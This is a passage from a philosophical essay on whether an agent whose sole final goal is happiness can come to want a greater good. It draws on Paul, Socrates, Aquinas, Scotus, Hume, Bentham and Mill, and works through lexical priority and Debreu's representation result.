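The philosopher L. A. Paul studies such changes in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of durian. Hearing that the fruit smells of dead rats does not tell you what it is like or how much you will value it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or aims. Having a child, Paul's standard case, is usually transformative in both ways. Paul (2019) also imagines that Dracula invites you to become a vampire,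 and you have to accept or decline without knowing what being one would be like.

Critics think that Paul exaggerates how much is out of reach. Elizabeth Harman points out that looking after a much younger sibling tells you something about being a parent, and Amy Kind argues that a good imagination can work up to parenthood from babysitting. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa give a reply that fits Ruth's goal especially well. They describe a mystery box that gives everyone who looks into it a good experience they can't describe, and it seems sensible to look. An agent that wants happiness, whatever it is, can likewise rely on other people's testimony to pursue a good that it can't yet appreciate. Agnes Callard's example is a person who takes up wine with no palate for it, acting on a provisional grasp of a good that she hopes to appreciate later.

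Tasting durian doesn't change the final goal, but personal transformation is harder to classify. Suppose Ruth has a child and finds that she would now rather be at home than at choir practice. She may have discovered a part of happiness that she had been missing. Or the experience may have changed what makes her happy, in which case her goal of being happy is the same but has new constituents. Or she may have come to want the child's good for its own sake, and would secure it even if that made her own life less happy. In that case she has a second final goal. Many parents would say this happened to them.

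### Telling a better understanding from a new goal

If a goal is defined by a measure, any change to the measure changes the goal. No rule this simple applies to a goal defined by a description. Without some test, an agent could call anything "happiness" and say that its goal had never changed.

One test is whether the earlier self would endorse the later one's wants. It gives a plausible answer in a case Derek Parfit describes. A young Russian socialist is due to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing. He knows what he would be giving up, and we can take his word that the rich man's aims would not be his. But Plato's lover, at the bottom of the ladder, might also refuse, out of ignorance, to become someone who cares more about laws than about faces.

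We could instead ask the earlier self to endorse the ways its wants might change, rather than the resulting wants. Ruth can decide now that she should trust the change if she tries teaching and is won over, but not if someone hypnotises her. She doesn't need to know what she will learn. This works better than asking what the earlier self would say if it were fully informed. If some goods can be appreciated only through experience, then informing the earlier self means giving it the experience, and it becomes the later self before it can answer.

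Endorsement by the later self is too easy to get. Parents are usually glad to have their particular children, and a successfully hypnotised person will also be glad of the change.

Another test is whether a new account of happiness preserves most of the clear cases. Ruth is sure that a life of constant pain and loneliness would not be happy, and that some of her evenings with friends were happy. If a new account overturns most of the judgments she is surest of, it is probably an account of something else. A few reversals are acceptable if the new account can explain the old mistake, as biologists can explain why people once counted whales as fish. Plato's lover does well on this test because he still thinks the first body is beautiful and only thinks its beauty is less important than he once did.

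This test can miss gradual change if we apply it only from one step to the next. Carel and Kidd argue in *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) that many transformative experiences build up over long periods. If Ruth dropped a tenth of her remaining clear cases each year, every year would look like continuity, but after twenty years she would have about 12 per cent of the original cases left. So we have to compare her present verdicts with her original ones as well as with last year's.

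Continuity of clear cases also doesn't reveal a change that may have happened to Ruth as a parent. She could still agree with all her old verdicts about which lives are happy, but no longer care only about being happy. To detect this change, we have to ask whether she would drop the new want if she became convinced that it did nothing for her happiness. She would stop wanting the tram at once, and probably the teaching, but she would still want her child's good.

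The dependence test can also miss a change of goal. An agent that had come to use the word "happiness" for obedience would pass it, since it would drop any want that did not serve obedience. That agent would fail the test of continuity of clear cases. An agent that passes both tests still wants only one thing for its own sake, and that thing is recognisably the happiness it started with. Ruth might pass the dependence test and find that about half of her clear cases had survived, with good explanations for only some of the losses. Then there may be no definite answer to whether she understands her old goal better or has a new one.

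## Does understanding a greater good make an agent want it?

Suppose Ruth concludes that teaching children to sing would make her happier than the choir does, and her conclusion passes both tests, so it is about the happiness she has always wanted. Judging that one good is greater than another, wanting it more, and pursuing it are still three different things.

Donald Davidson's *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) connects judging, wanting and acting with two principles. The first is that if someone judges that it would be better to do x than y, she wants to do x more than y. The second is that if she wants to do x more than y, and believes she is free to do either, she will do x if she intentionally does either. Both sound plausible, but together they imply that people never freely and intentionally do what they judge to be worse, which people seem to do every day. Anselm's argument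 about the angel depends on the first principle, which takes us from judging to wanting.

In this section, an agent understands that a good is greater if it correctly believes this and can see why. The definition leaves out wanting on purpose. If someone had to feel drawn to teaching to count as understanding how good it is, understanding would include wanting by definition. Socrates, Aquinas, Scotus and Hume disagree about whether an agent that understands that a good is greater will come to want it.

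### Socrates: nobody knowingly passes up the better

In Plato's *Meno* (77b–78b), Meno claims that some people want bad things, and that some of them know the things are bad. Socrates asks whether those in the second group expect the things to benefit or harm them. If they expect a benefit, they do not really know that the things are bad. If they expect harm, they expect to be wretched to that extent, and nobody wants to be wretched. Those who mistake bad things for good ones still want something good, just as a man who drinks from a poisoned glass wants a drink and not poison.

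This shows at most that people do not want what they think is bad for them, not that they want the greater of two goods. Socrates argues for the second claim in the *Protagoras* (352–358). Most people, he says, believe that someone can know what is best, be able to do it, and do something else because pleasure overcomes her. He thinks these people would admit, if pressed, that by "good" they mean what is pleasant in the long run. In that case, "she did the worse thing because pleasure overcame her" means "she did the worse thing because good overcame her", which is absurd if the good that overcame her was smaller than the good she gave up. Socrates concludes that she must have misjudged the size of the goods.

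He blames distance, because pleasures that are close in time look larger than they are, as nearby objects do. Suppose that on Friday Ruth can go drinking with friends, worth 5 points of happiness, or have an early night and sing well in Saturday's concert, worth 8. Suppose also that the size each good appears to her is its real size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday the drinks look like 5/5 = 1 and the concert like 8/6, or about 1.3, so she plans an early night. On Friday the drinks look like 5 and the concert like 8/2 = 4, so she goes out. The psychologist George Ainslie used curves of roughly this shape to explain why people reverse their plans like this.

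Socrates says that a skill of measurement would take away the power of such appearances. Ruth would compare 8 with 5 and stay in. But a straight stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, Ruth might do the sum on Friday, believe the answer, and still be more attracted to the drinks. Socrates has to say either that this cannot happen or that Ruth temporarily stops knowing that staying in is better.

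His argument is strongest for an agent who cares only about the amount of one thing, because the larger option gives her everything the smaller one would, and more. But if she wants several things for their own sake, choosing the greater good can mean losing something that it does not replace.

### Weakness of will

The standard objection to Socrates is that people sometimes act against their own better judgement, which is called weakness of will. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that the Socratic view plainly conflicts with how things appear, but he tries to explain the appearances while keeping part of that view.

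Aristotle distinguishes between having knowledge and using it. A sleeping geometer still knows geometry. Strong desire can put people in a similar state, in which they say what they ought to do the way a drunk recites poetry. In his example, someone holds a general rule against tasting sweet things, but also believes that sweet things are pleasant. She sees that the food in front of her is sweet. If her appetite is aroused, it connects what she sees with the thought of pleasure, and she eats without applying the rule. Aristotle concludes that Socrates was partly right, because people never act against knowledge they are fully using at the time.

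Hoffmann's *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy* describes the theory medieval readers took from this. On that theory, choices necessarily follow judgements about what is worth choosing, and people act against their better judgement only because a passion interferes with their thinking.

People can also give in to temptation calmly. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert divided into one for each person at the table, without losing his head or snatching. Davidson also wanted to allow for people like this while keeping both his principles, so he distinguished between two judgements. Austin could judge that taking one portion is better, all things considered, and still not conclude unconditionally that it is better. Only the unconditional judgement determines what he wants. This is consistent, but it makes the link between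 judging and wanting less useful, since a person can finish weighing the reasons and still not reach the judgement that determines what she wants.

Augustine thought his will kept him from acting on a truth he already accepted. *Scotus's Analysis of the Structure of the Will* (Koszkało, 2023) discusses the passage of the *Confessions* in which Augustine is convinced by the truth but can only answer, like a man half asleep, "in a little while". He says that old habits and a new resolve divided his will, and that the resolve was genuine but too weak. He does not blame passion for clouding his mind.

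Each of these cases involves something besides a judgement and a desire for happiness. Aristotle's eater has an aroused appetite and Augustine has old habits. Austin's conflict, if he has one, is between his own enjoyment and fairness to the other diners, which he could care about for its own sake. Anselm's angel has no body to supply appetites, no past in which to form habits, and no second final goal. Hoffmann explains that medieval theologians valued the fall of the angels as a test case partly because they could not attribute it to passion, prior bad habits or ignorance. Weakness of will is therefore a good reason to doubt that Ruth must want what she judges best, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the angel must.

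Even the angel's single desire might attach to particular goods with a strength that doesn't match how great it judges them to be, as Ruth's did on Friday. Having one final goal doesn't rule this out.

### Aquinas: happiness compels, particular goods do not

Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), the Dominican theologian who did most to bring Aristotle into Christian thought, gives a more complicated answer in *The Will*, question 82 of the first part of his *Summa theologiae*. Medieval writers often say that the will wants or the intellect judges, but as Hoffmann points out, they also held that, strictly speaking, the person acts through both.

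Aquinas thinks that a person wants happiness by necessity, because she is naturally inclined to it. He distinguishes this from being forced, which goes against a person's inclination. He compares wanting happiness to the way people accept the first principles of reasoning. Someone who understands that a whole is greater than its part cannot help agreeing, but does not feel coerced.

But the happiness she necessarily wants is happiness in general. Later in the *Summa* (I-II q. 5 a. 8), Aquinas distinguishes the general idea of happiness, a good that completely satisfies the will, from the particular thing in which happiness is found. Everyone wants happiness in the general sense, but not everyone wants the particular thing, because not everyone knows what it is. This is close to having a goal fixed by description.

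The comparison with reasoning also explains when someone would have to want a particular good. People must accept a theorem once they see that it follows from principles they accept, but not before, and they never have to accept a claim that has no such connection. In the same way, someone who wants to cross the sea has to want a ship. Ruth would have to want to teach only if she could not be happy without teaching and was certain of this. Aquinas believes that people cannot be truly happy without God, but that only those who see God directly are certain enough of this to have to want him. He allows a few exceptions, such as existing and being alive, which everyone has to want because nobody could be happy without them (I-II q. 10 a. 2).

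This leaves an agent with one final goal a good deal of freedom. Every particular good has some feature that makes it attractive and lacks some other good that the agent could want. Ruth can accurately think of teaching as useful and affectionate work, or as tiring work that would take up her Tuesdays. Aquinas holds that a person can direct her own thinking, so she has some control over which features she dwells on and, through them, over what she wants. She can even stop thinking about happiness for a while, and then she does not actively want it, but she cannot think of it and reject it.

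Aquinas considers Anselm's comparative claim in an objection to his own view (I-II q. 13 a. 6). The objection is that a hungry man has no reason to move towards either of two equally appetising portions of food at the same distance, and if he cannot choose between equals, still less can he choose the option that seems worse. Aquinas replies that when two things are equal in one respect, a person can find some other respect in which one is superior. This reply directly addresses only equal options, but it extends naturally to cases like Ruth's, where teaching may be the better life but the choir has the advantage of being restful.

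Whether this leaves Ruth free to want the lesser good more depends on what happiness is. In *The Will*, Aquinas says that no single option determines what a person wants "because the good is complex". If happiness were a single quantity, the restfulness of choir evenings would already be part of the total, and Ruth could not sensibly count it again in the choir's favour. Dwelling on particular features would also not help when one life contains everything good in another and something more, because an agent that compared the two would find no reason to prefer the lesser one. So the freedom Aquinas describes exists mainly among goods that each have something the other lacks, and it shrinks as the agent's goods become easier to measure on one scale.

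### Scotus: an appetite must follow, but a free will need not

John Duns Scotus (c. 1266–1308), a Franciscan, thought this was not enough freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus* explains his complaint that Aquinas seems to picture options spread over time, so that Ruth wants the choir while she thinks of its good side and wants teaching while she thinks of the good side of teaching. Scotus wants her to have both options at the moment of choice. He does not see how she could if her will were only an intellectual appetite, meaning an inclination towards whatever her intellect presents as good for her.

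In *Ordinatio* II d. 6 q. 2, Scotus borrows Anselm's example of an angel that has an affection for advantage and nothing to moderate it. In his view, this angel could not help wanting advantageous things, and wanting the best of them most, so nobody could blame it. Its desire would be related to its intellect as the desire to look is related to sight, and the most beautiful visible thing attracts sight most. The passage, as translated in *The Two-Wills Theory in the Franciscan Tradition* (Schumacher 2024), adds that a free will can hold back from this inclination by withholding the act of wanting or by wanting the thing less intensely than it is naturally inclined to.

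That second way is relevant to a gap in Anselm's argument. Anselm seems to claim that the angel's desire grows stronger, but his argument supports only the claim that the angel prefers the greater happiness. Scotus gives a reason for the stronger claim. An unmoderated appetite desires as intensely as it can, so a better object would produce a stronger desire. But he assumes without proof that unmoderated appetites work this way.

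For Duns Scotus this angel is a fiction, because every real will is free. In *Ordinatio I/D1/Q4*, he asks whether a person who has happiness in mind must want it. He answers no, because a person can will happiness, will against it, or simply not will it. Aquinas's claim that nobody can reject happiness rules out only willing against it. According to Koszkało, Scotus thinks a person cannot deliberately stop willing altogether, because deciding to stop would be an act of will. But she can decide not to form any want about one particular object. Ruth might see clearly that teaching would make her happier and decide not to form any want about it this year.

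His most interesting argument concerns attention:

1. Anything that acts by necessity when nothing impedes it will remove an impediment if it can.
2. Nobody can want happiness without thinking of it, so failing to think of it is an impediment, and a person can remove it by keeping her mind on happiness.
3. So if people necessarily wanted happiness whenever they thought of it, they would necessarily keep thinking of it whenever they could.
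4. But people turn their minds from happiness to other things as freely as they turn from anything else.
5. So people do not necessarily want happiness when they think of it.

Duns Scotus considers the reply that the necessity is conditional, beginning only once happiness has come to mind. He answers that a stone also falls only if nothing is in its way, but it would push the obstacle aside if it could. He also considers the suggestion that stray mental images distract people against their will. That might explain some lapses, but in his experience people also turn away deliberately.

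A defender of Aquinas can also reply to step 4 that turning one's attention away from happiness can serve the desire for it. Ruth stops thinking about happiness to fill in her tax return, which she does because a fine would make her less happy. Someone who thought about happiness all day would probably be rather unhappy. Such shifts of attention are therefore poor evidence that the desire has stopped. They do show that the desire cannot be one continuous act, but Scotus's opponents need not think that it is.

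Scotus agrees with them that there is a standing inclination to happiness. Augustine said that everyone wants to be happy, and told of an actor who promised to tell a theatre crowd what they all wanted. Scotus accepts that "to be happy" would have been the right answer. But the people hurrying to the show were not all thinking about happiness, so they were not all actively wanting it. They were ready to want it if it came to mind. In this early part of the *Ordinatio* he leaves open whether anyone could will against happiness. In a later part (IV d. 49) he says that nobody can will against happiness or want misery, but that it does not follow that anyone has to want happiness.

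Scotus applies the same reasoning to greater and lesser goods. Although evidence compels the intellect to assent, no amount of goodness compels the will, and a person assents as freely to a greater good as to a lesser one. This denies that understanding a greater good must make an agent want it more. His view need not mean that people often disregard what they understand. According to one of the Gifford Lectures, Scotus's reputation for exalting the will over the intellect is undeserved, because he thinks that people always, or almost always, act as their intellect directs.

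The philosopher Peter King argues that Scotus kept Anselm's words but rejected his account. For Anselm, the inclinations to happiness and to justice are separate, and a creature can lose the inclination to justice. Scotus treats them as one will considered in two ways, as an appetite and as free. He identifies the inborn affection for justice with the will's freedom, so a fallen angel still has it. On King's reading, Scotus turned a theory about two sources of motivation into a theory about a will that regulates itself. Schumacher reaches a similar conclusion by tracing the Franciscan theory to John of La Rochelle in the 1230s, who attributed it to the Greek theologian John of Damascus rather than to Anselm.

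King's case is persuasive, and it matters for what the thought experiment proves. Anselm and Scotus agree that an angel with only the will for happiness must want the greatest happiness it knows of, Anselm because it has no other motive and Scotus because it has no power to hold back. An angel that had this power but no motive except happiness would separate the two explanations. It could hold back when waiting served its happiness, for instance by putting off a decision until it understood its options better. If Anselm is right that there is no willing without a motive, it could not refrain from wanting the greater happiness when it had nothing to gain by refraining. Scotus would say that it could, and that its having a will is all the explanation there is. Many people will find that this leaves the choice unexplained, and Scotus would probably agree.

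### Hume: understanding redirects desires that are already there

All three of these philosophers assume that a person is naturally drawn to what she sees as good. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) thought that forming a true belief about something never moves anyone by itself.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reasoning can only trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discover facts, especially about causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes, and if he did not care about debts or money, the total would not matter to him. Likewise, discovering that one thing causes another makes no difference to someone who is indifferent to both. Reason can remove a desire that depends on a mistake, by showing that a feared object does not exist or that a plan will not work, but it has an effect only where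 there is already some desire.

Hume also argues that desires cannot be unreasonable in themselves, because they do not represent anything and so cannot misrepresent anything. He concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's lesser good to one's greater good, and this is the conclusion that most directly threatens Anselm's argument. Hume can also explain weakness of will, since people have calm desires, such as a concern for their future, and violent ones, such as anger, and sometimes the violent ones are stronger.

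Whether an agent on this theory can come to want something really new depends on the desire it starts with. If you want to meet the author of a certain novel and learn that she is your neighbour, you now want to meet your neighbour, to whom you had never given a thought. Similarly, if Ruth wants to be happy, whatever that involves, and comes to believe that teaching is part of being happy, she can come to want to teach. Her belief has only redirected a desire she already had, as Hume requires, but the want is new and may be for something she had never heard of before.

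Hume himself includes a desire of about the right kind. He lists among the calm passions a general appetite for good considered simply as such, although by "good" he means pleasure. His theory covers learning that something causes what one wants, and later philosophers have extended it to cover learning that something is *part* of what one wants. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams counts working out what would make for an entertaining evening, when one wants entertainment, as reasoning from existing desires. This reasoning specifies what the goal consists of, so the extension is less useful for an agent whose goal is fixed by a measure. Such an agent can discover new means to happiness but no new parts of it.

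Some philosophers reject Hume's starting point. Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), argues that a person can acquire a desire by recognising a reason, with no earlier desire behind it. If he is right, understanding moves people more easily than Hume thought. But this is a problem for the thought experiment, because seeing what is valuable about teaching might lead Ruth to want to teach for its own sake, even if it did nothing for her happiness. She would then have a second final goal. Hume's theory makes it easier to see how an agent could keep acquiring wants and still want only one thing for its own sake.

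### "Can want" and "must want"

For an agent with happiness as its only final goal, the four answers have these implications:

| | Can it come to want a greater good? | Must it want the greater good more? |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates | Yes, by learning that the good is greater | Yes, for as long as it has that knowledge |
| Aquinas | Yes, because wanting happiness in general extends to whatever it sees as part of happiness or a way to it | Only if it is certain that it cannot be happy without that good, or can see nothing to be said for the lesser one |
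| Duns Scotus | Yes, because its intellect can present new goods to its will | Yes, if its will is only an appetite; no, if its will is free |
| Hume | Yes, if it wants happiness as such and believes that the good belongs to happiness | No, unless its desires happen to be as strong as it judges the goods to be great |

Scotus and Hume both answer "no", but they deny different things. Scotus denies that anything *makes* a free agent want the greater good, though he still thinks people ought to want goods in a certain order. Hume believes that human wants have causes as regular as any in nature, but he denies that reason *requires* anyone to want the greater good. One could therefore agree with Scotus about causes and still hold, against Hume, that an agent is making a mistake if it doesn't want what it judges to be the greater happiness.

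The case that understanding a greater good can make an agent want it is very strong, since it holds even on Hume's theory, which gives understanding the least power to move anyone. The case that it must do so is strongest for an agent like Anselm's angel, which has no passions, bad habits or rival goals to get in the way. Even this angel could fail to want the greater good if it could hold back for no reason, or if its desire did not follow its judgement. Anselm rules out the first possibility by denying that anyone wills without a motive. To rule out the second, he has to stipulate that the angel's desire for happiness by nature follows its judgement of how great each happiness is.

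## Can one kind of happiness rank above another if only happiness counts?

If an agent's desires follow its judgement of how great each happiness is, it needs a way to make that judgement. The English philosophers Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) and John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) were both hedonists, who held that only pleasure and the absence of pain are good for their own sake. Bentham thought the agent could judge by adding up the pleasure and subtracting the pain. Mill thought that some pleasures are better in kind, so that a little of one can be worth more than a lot of another. If Mill was right, an agent that wants only happiness could learn of a greater happiness that does not contain more pleasure.

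### Bentham's sum

In chapter 4 of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham explains that a pleasure is worth more to a person if it is more intense, lasts longer, is more certain or comes sooner. To judge an action, we also count the further pleasures and pains it is likely to lead to, then subtract the total pain from the total pleasure. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every decision, but he thought people should keep it in mind.

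Suppose that a choir evening gives Ruth two hours of pleasure at an intensity of 7, and a hot bath gives her one hour at an intensity of 3. If we multiply intensity by duration and leave certainty and delay aside, the evening is worth 14 and the bath 3, so five baths are better than one evening. On this scheme, "greater happiness" means only a larger total, and enough of any pleasure, however slight, can outweigh any other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, call this the Archimedean property of value, by analogy with the fact that adding a small positive number to itself enough times will reach any larger number.

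Philosophers often sum up Bentham's view in a maxim he did not write, that "quantity of pleasure being equal", push-pin (a children's game) is as good as poetry. An editor's note to Bentham's *The Rationale of Reward* traces the wording to a misquotation by Mill. Bentham wrote that, "prejudice apart", push-pin is of equal value with music and poetry, and his sentence does not mention quantity. Vergara (2011), in *Bentham and Mill on the "Quality" of Pleasures*, adds that Bentham was discussing the value of these pastimes to society, and that he elsewhere lists the "quality" of a punishment separately from its intensity and duration. The historical Bentham may therefore have been closer to Mill than the textbooks suggest. But his chapter on measurement contains no rule by which quality could override a total, so the usual reading fairly describes how he would have a single person compare pleasures.

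### Mill's test

In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill says that earlier utilitarians had defended mental pleasures mainly by arguing that they last longer, cost less and carry fewer risks. Bentham's sum of pleasures and pains could include all of these advantages. Mill thinks earlier utilitarians could also have said, without any inconsistency, that mental pleasures are better in themselves.

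According to Mill's test, one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and not because they feel they ought to. If they would keep it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that their nature is capable of, it is superior in quality, and quantity is "of small account" in comparison. Mill is confident that the pleasures of intellect, feeling and imagination pass this test. He says no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that fools are more satisfied with their lot.

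This requires Mill to separate happiness from contentment. He thinks a being with few capacities is most likely to satisfy them all, but a being with many may be happier even though it will always find its happiness imperfect. On his view, a well-fed pig might have nothing left to want, like Anselm's rewarded angels, so contentment is not a reliable sign of great happiness.

### The quality or quantity dilemma

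The philosopher F. H. Bradley attacked Mill's proposal in *Pleasure for Pleasure's Sake*, a chapter of his *Ethical Studies* (1876). Bradley argues that if a higher pleasure is higher because it is more intense, or because it leads to more pleasure later, then quality is just quantity. If it is higher regardless of quantity, Mill has abandoned the principle that we should aim at the greatest amount of pleasure. Bradley also asks how anyone could choose between a small amount of a higher pleasure and a large amount of a lower one. He concludes that "you must go to quantity or nothing", because comparing the two would require measuring both in the same unit.

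Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, ranked pleasures only by quantity. Bronaugh (2020), in *The Utility of Quality*, quotes him as accepting distinctions of quality as grounds for preference only so far as they resolve into distinctions of quantity. G. E. Moore thought that Mill had in fact given up hedonism, and in 1903 he argued for this by comparing pleasure to colour. If colour were the only good thing, there could be no reason to prefer red to blue unless red were more of a colour. He concluded that anyone who prefers one of two equal pleasures must value something other than pleasure.

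Fletcher (2008), in *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value*, argues that Mill is consistent, using the example of two people, one reading Plato and one swinging on an office chair, whose pleasures are equally intense and equally long. Moore would say that if the Plato reader's situation is better, something besides pleasure makes it better, such as the use of a higher faculty. Fletcher replies that quality could be a feature of the pleasure itself, like intensity, so that one pleasure could be better than another without being more of a pleasure. Nothing in Moore's theory of value, Fletcher argues, shows that only intensity and duration count. Moore also held that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. By that principle, a pleasure worth 5 and the use of a higher faculty, worth 0 by itself, could together be worth 10, while the same pleasure combined with the use of a lower faculty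 would still be worth 5.

The philosopher Roger Crisp suggests another reply, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report. Mill may have meant that a pleasure's value depends on how pleasant it is, and that its pleasantness depends on both quantity and quality, as a field's area depends on both length and width. All pleasures would then fall on a single scale, but intensity and duration alone would not determine a pleasure's place on it.

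Both replies free Mill from contradiction, but Crisp's is more useful to an agent with one final goal. If the higher pleasure is more pleasant, an agent that wants pleasure has a reason to want it more. If it is better without being more pleasant, the agent has no reason to prefer it, just as someone who only wants to own as many books as possible has no reason to prefer good ones. To prefer it, the agent would have to want *good* pleasures, which means its goal would have included a standard of quality from the start.

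Moore's objection is also less of a problem for an agent that wants only happiness than for a hedonist. Suppose he is right that anyone who ranks Plato above the office chair is valuing the use of reason. Then pleasure is not the only thing they value, but happiness still could be, because using one's reason may be part of being happy. Bradley noticed that Mill drifts toward this view, first using "happiness" as another word for pleasure and later using it to mean something like the life we prefer, with various ingredients. Bradley rightly says that this abandons hedonism altogether. But an agent whose goal is fixed by description can abandon hedonism without changing its goal, if hedonism was only its best guess about what happiness is.

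### Can experienced judges settle the ranking?

Mill expected his judges to disagree sometimes, and said that the majority's verdict must then be final. He argued that we have no other way to settle even which of two pains is more acute. Bradley objected that what most people prefer most of the time cannot show what I ought to prefer.

Ruth's more practical worry is whether the vote tells her what would make *her* happy. If eight out of ten judges prefer singing to hill-walking and she has tried neither, the vote is good evidence that singing would make her happier. But if she has tried both and is one of the two dissenters, the other eight seem to give her little reason to change her mind about which she enjoys more. They might still be right about which is better for her if happiness is a fully developed life, but then they would be judging something other than pleasure.

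Majority voting may not even produce an ordering. Suppose one judge ranks poetry first, then music, then philosophy. A second ranks music first, then philosophy, then poetry, and a third ranks philosophy first, then poetry, then music. Two of the three prefer poetry to music, two prefer music to philosophy, and two prefer philosophy to poetry. Each judge is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, as the French mathematician Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century.

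Judges can also lose their capacity to enjoy one of the pleasures. Mill admits that many people begin with a youthful enthusiasm for noble things and later sink into indolence and selfishness. He denies that they prefer the lower pleasures, because he believes they had already lost the capacity for nobler feelings, which he calls "a very tender plant", through disuse. He also discounts people who give in to temptation and choose a nearer good they know is the lesser, as Ruth did when she went drinking before the concert.

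Both things certainly happen, but they can be used to explain away any unwelcome verdict. If giving up poetry for push-pin is itself proof that someone can no longer enjoy poetry, then no one's choice can ever count against poetry in Mill's test. To make the test fair, we would first find out whether she still enjoys reading poems, then ask her which pleasure she would rather keep.

Acquiring a refined taste can also spoil simpler pleasures. After years among professional singers, Ruth might wince at the pub singalongs she once loved. Her preference for the concert hall would then show what is best for someone with her present ear, but not whether she was better off acquiring it. Mill asks for judges who are equally capable of enjoying both pleasures. There may be few of them, and perhaps none when the choice is between whole lives. Socrates has never enjoyed a meal as a pig does, with no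 idea that life could offer anything else, although Mill says that Socrates knows both sides of the question and a pig or a fool knows only one.

People also have mixed motives for their preferences. Mill tells his judges to ignore moral obligation, but he thinks their unwillingness to sink to a lower kind of life may come partly from pride, the love of liberty and, above all, a sense of dignity. He counts dignity as part of happiness. But if someone also wants dignity for its own sake, her refusal to become a fool is weak evidence that thinking is the better pleasure. The preferences of Anselm's angel would be better evidence on this point, because the angel could prefer only what it believed would make it happier.

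### Haydn, the oyster and lexical priority

In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), Crisp imagines a soul waiting to be born. An angel offers it either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to 77, wrote much wonderful music and enjoyed his success, or the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is mild and unvarying, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul chooses Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

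By Bentham's method, the soul should accept the oyster's life if it is long enough. If each year of Haydn's life is worth 10,000 units and each year of the oyster's is worth 1, the oyster's life becomes the better one after 770,000 years. Many people would still choose Haydn's. In a passage that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote, Derek Parfit similarly prefers a century of ecstasy to an everlasting life whose only good things are muzak and potatoes.

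Jonathan Riley, a Mill scholar, argues that a hedonist can defend such preferences only by holding that the higher pleasure is infinitely better. If a unit of it were worth some finite number of units of the lower pleasure, the difference in quality would disappear. He reads Mill as ranking kinds of pleasure in a hierarchy that gives higher pleasures lexical priority, which means that any gain in them outweighs every possible gain in lower ones. The term comes from the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties.

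We can write each option as a pair (x, y), where x is the amount of higher pleasure and y the amount of lower. Then (x, y) is better than (x′, y′) if x is greater than x′, or if x equals x′ and y is greater than y′. For example, (3, 0) is better than (2, 1,000,000), and (3, 5) is better than (3, 4). The ordering is complete, because one of these rules ranks any two pairs that differ. So Bradley was wrong to think that a small amount of higher pleasure and a large amount of lower pleasure cannot be compared without a common denomination. He made a stronger point when he added that the higher pleasures, such as philosophy, love and art, would also conflict with one another, since ranking higher pleasures above lower ones does not settle those conflicts.

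If singing had lexical priority over baths, Ruth would give up every bath she might ever have for one more minute of singing, or for a slightly better chance of that minute. Baths would affect her choices only when two options were exactly equal in singing, which would hardly ever happen.

The evidence does not support anything so extreme. Mill's test is whether people would give up a pleasure altogether. Ruth might refuse to give up singing for any number of baths and still miss a practice for one bath on a cold evening. Crisp's case likewise compares the whole of Haydn's life with the oyster's. The soul could sensibly prefer Haydn's 77 years to any length of oyster life, and still prefer a pleasant century as an oyster to a single minute as Haydn.

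Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call one good *strongly superior* to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other, and *weakly superior* if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. Lexical priority implies strong superiority, but people's reactions to Haydn and the oyster support only weak superiority.

### Why no single number can represent a lexical ranking

A complete ordering usually seems to be the kind of thing that a score could express, with better options getting higher scores. In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu showed that this fails for lexical priority when both goods can come in any real-numbered amount. The proof is by contradiction:

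1. Suppose that some function u gives every pair (x, y) a real number, and that better pairs always get higher numbers.
2. Choose any amount x of the higher good. The pair (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). The numbers between them form an interval, which belongs to x.
3. Now take a larger amount, x′. The pair (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1), so the interval belonging to x′ lies entirely above the one belonging to x. No two intervals overlap.
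4. Between any two real numbers there is a rational number, that is, a fraction made of whole numbers. Pick one from each interval. Since the intervals do not overlap, each amount x now has a rational number of its own.
5. But there are too few rationals for that. One can arrange all the rationals in a list with a first, a second, a third and so on, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can include every real number.
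6. So there is no such function u.

The proof uses only two amounts of the lower good, 0 and 1, so the ranking is hard to represent with numbers because the higher good varies continuously, not because lower pleasures pile up. If higher pleasures came only in whole units, the formula x + y/(y + 1) would represent the ranking for any y ≥ 0, where x is the amount of the higher good and y the amount of the lower. It gives (3, 0) a score of 3 and (2, 1,000,000) a score just below 3. More generally, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz cite a standard theorem that real numbers can represent any complete ordering whose levels of value can be put in a list.

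Scoring every option guarantees a complete ordering, but an agent could rank every possible life against every other without maximising any single real-valued quantity. For example, it could give each life two scores and use the second only to break ties on the first.

### From a superior good to an inferior one in small steps

Suppose that a Haydn quartet with 10,000 notes is cut one note at a time until a single note is left. Suppose also that every version gives some pleasure, that each cut makes the music slightly worse, and that some number of evenings with the full quartet is better than any number of evenings with the single note. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove in *Millian Superiorities* (2005) that if the ordering is complete, there must be two versions, one note apart, where the fuller is weakly superior to the other, meaning that some number of evenings with the fuller version is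 better than any number with the other.

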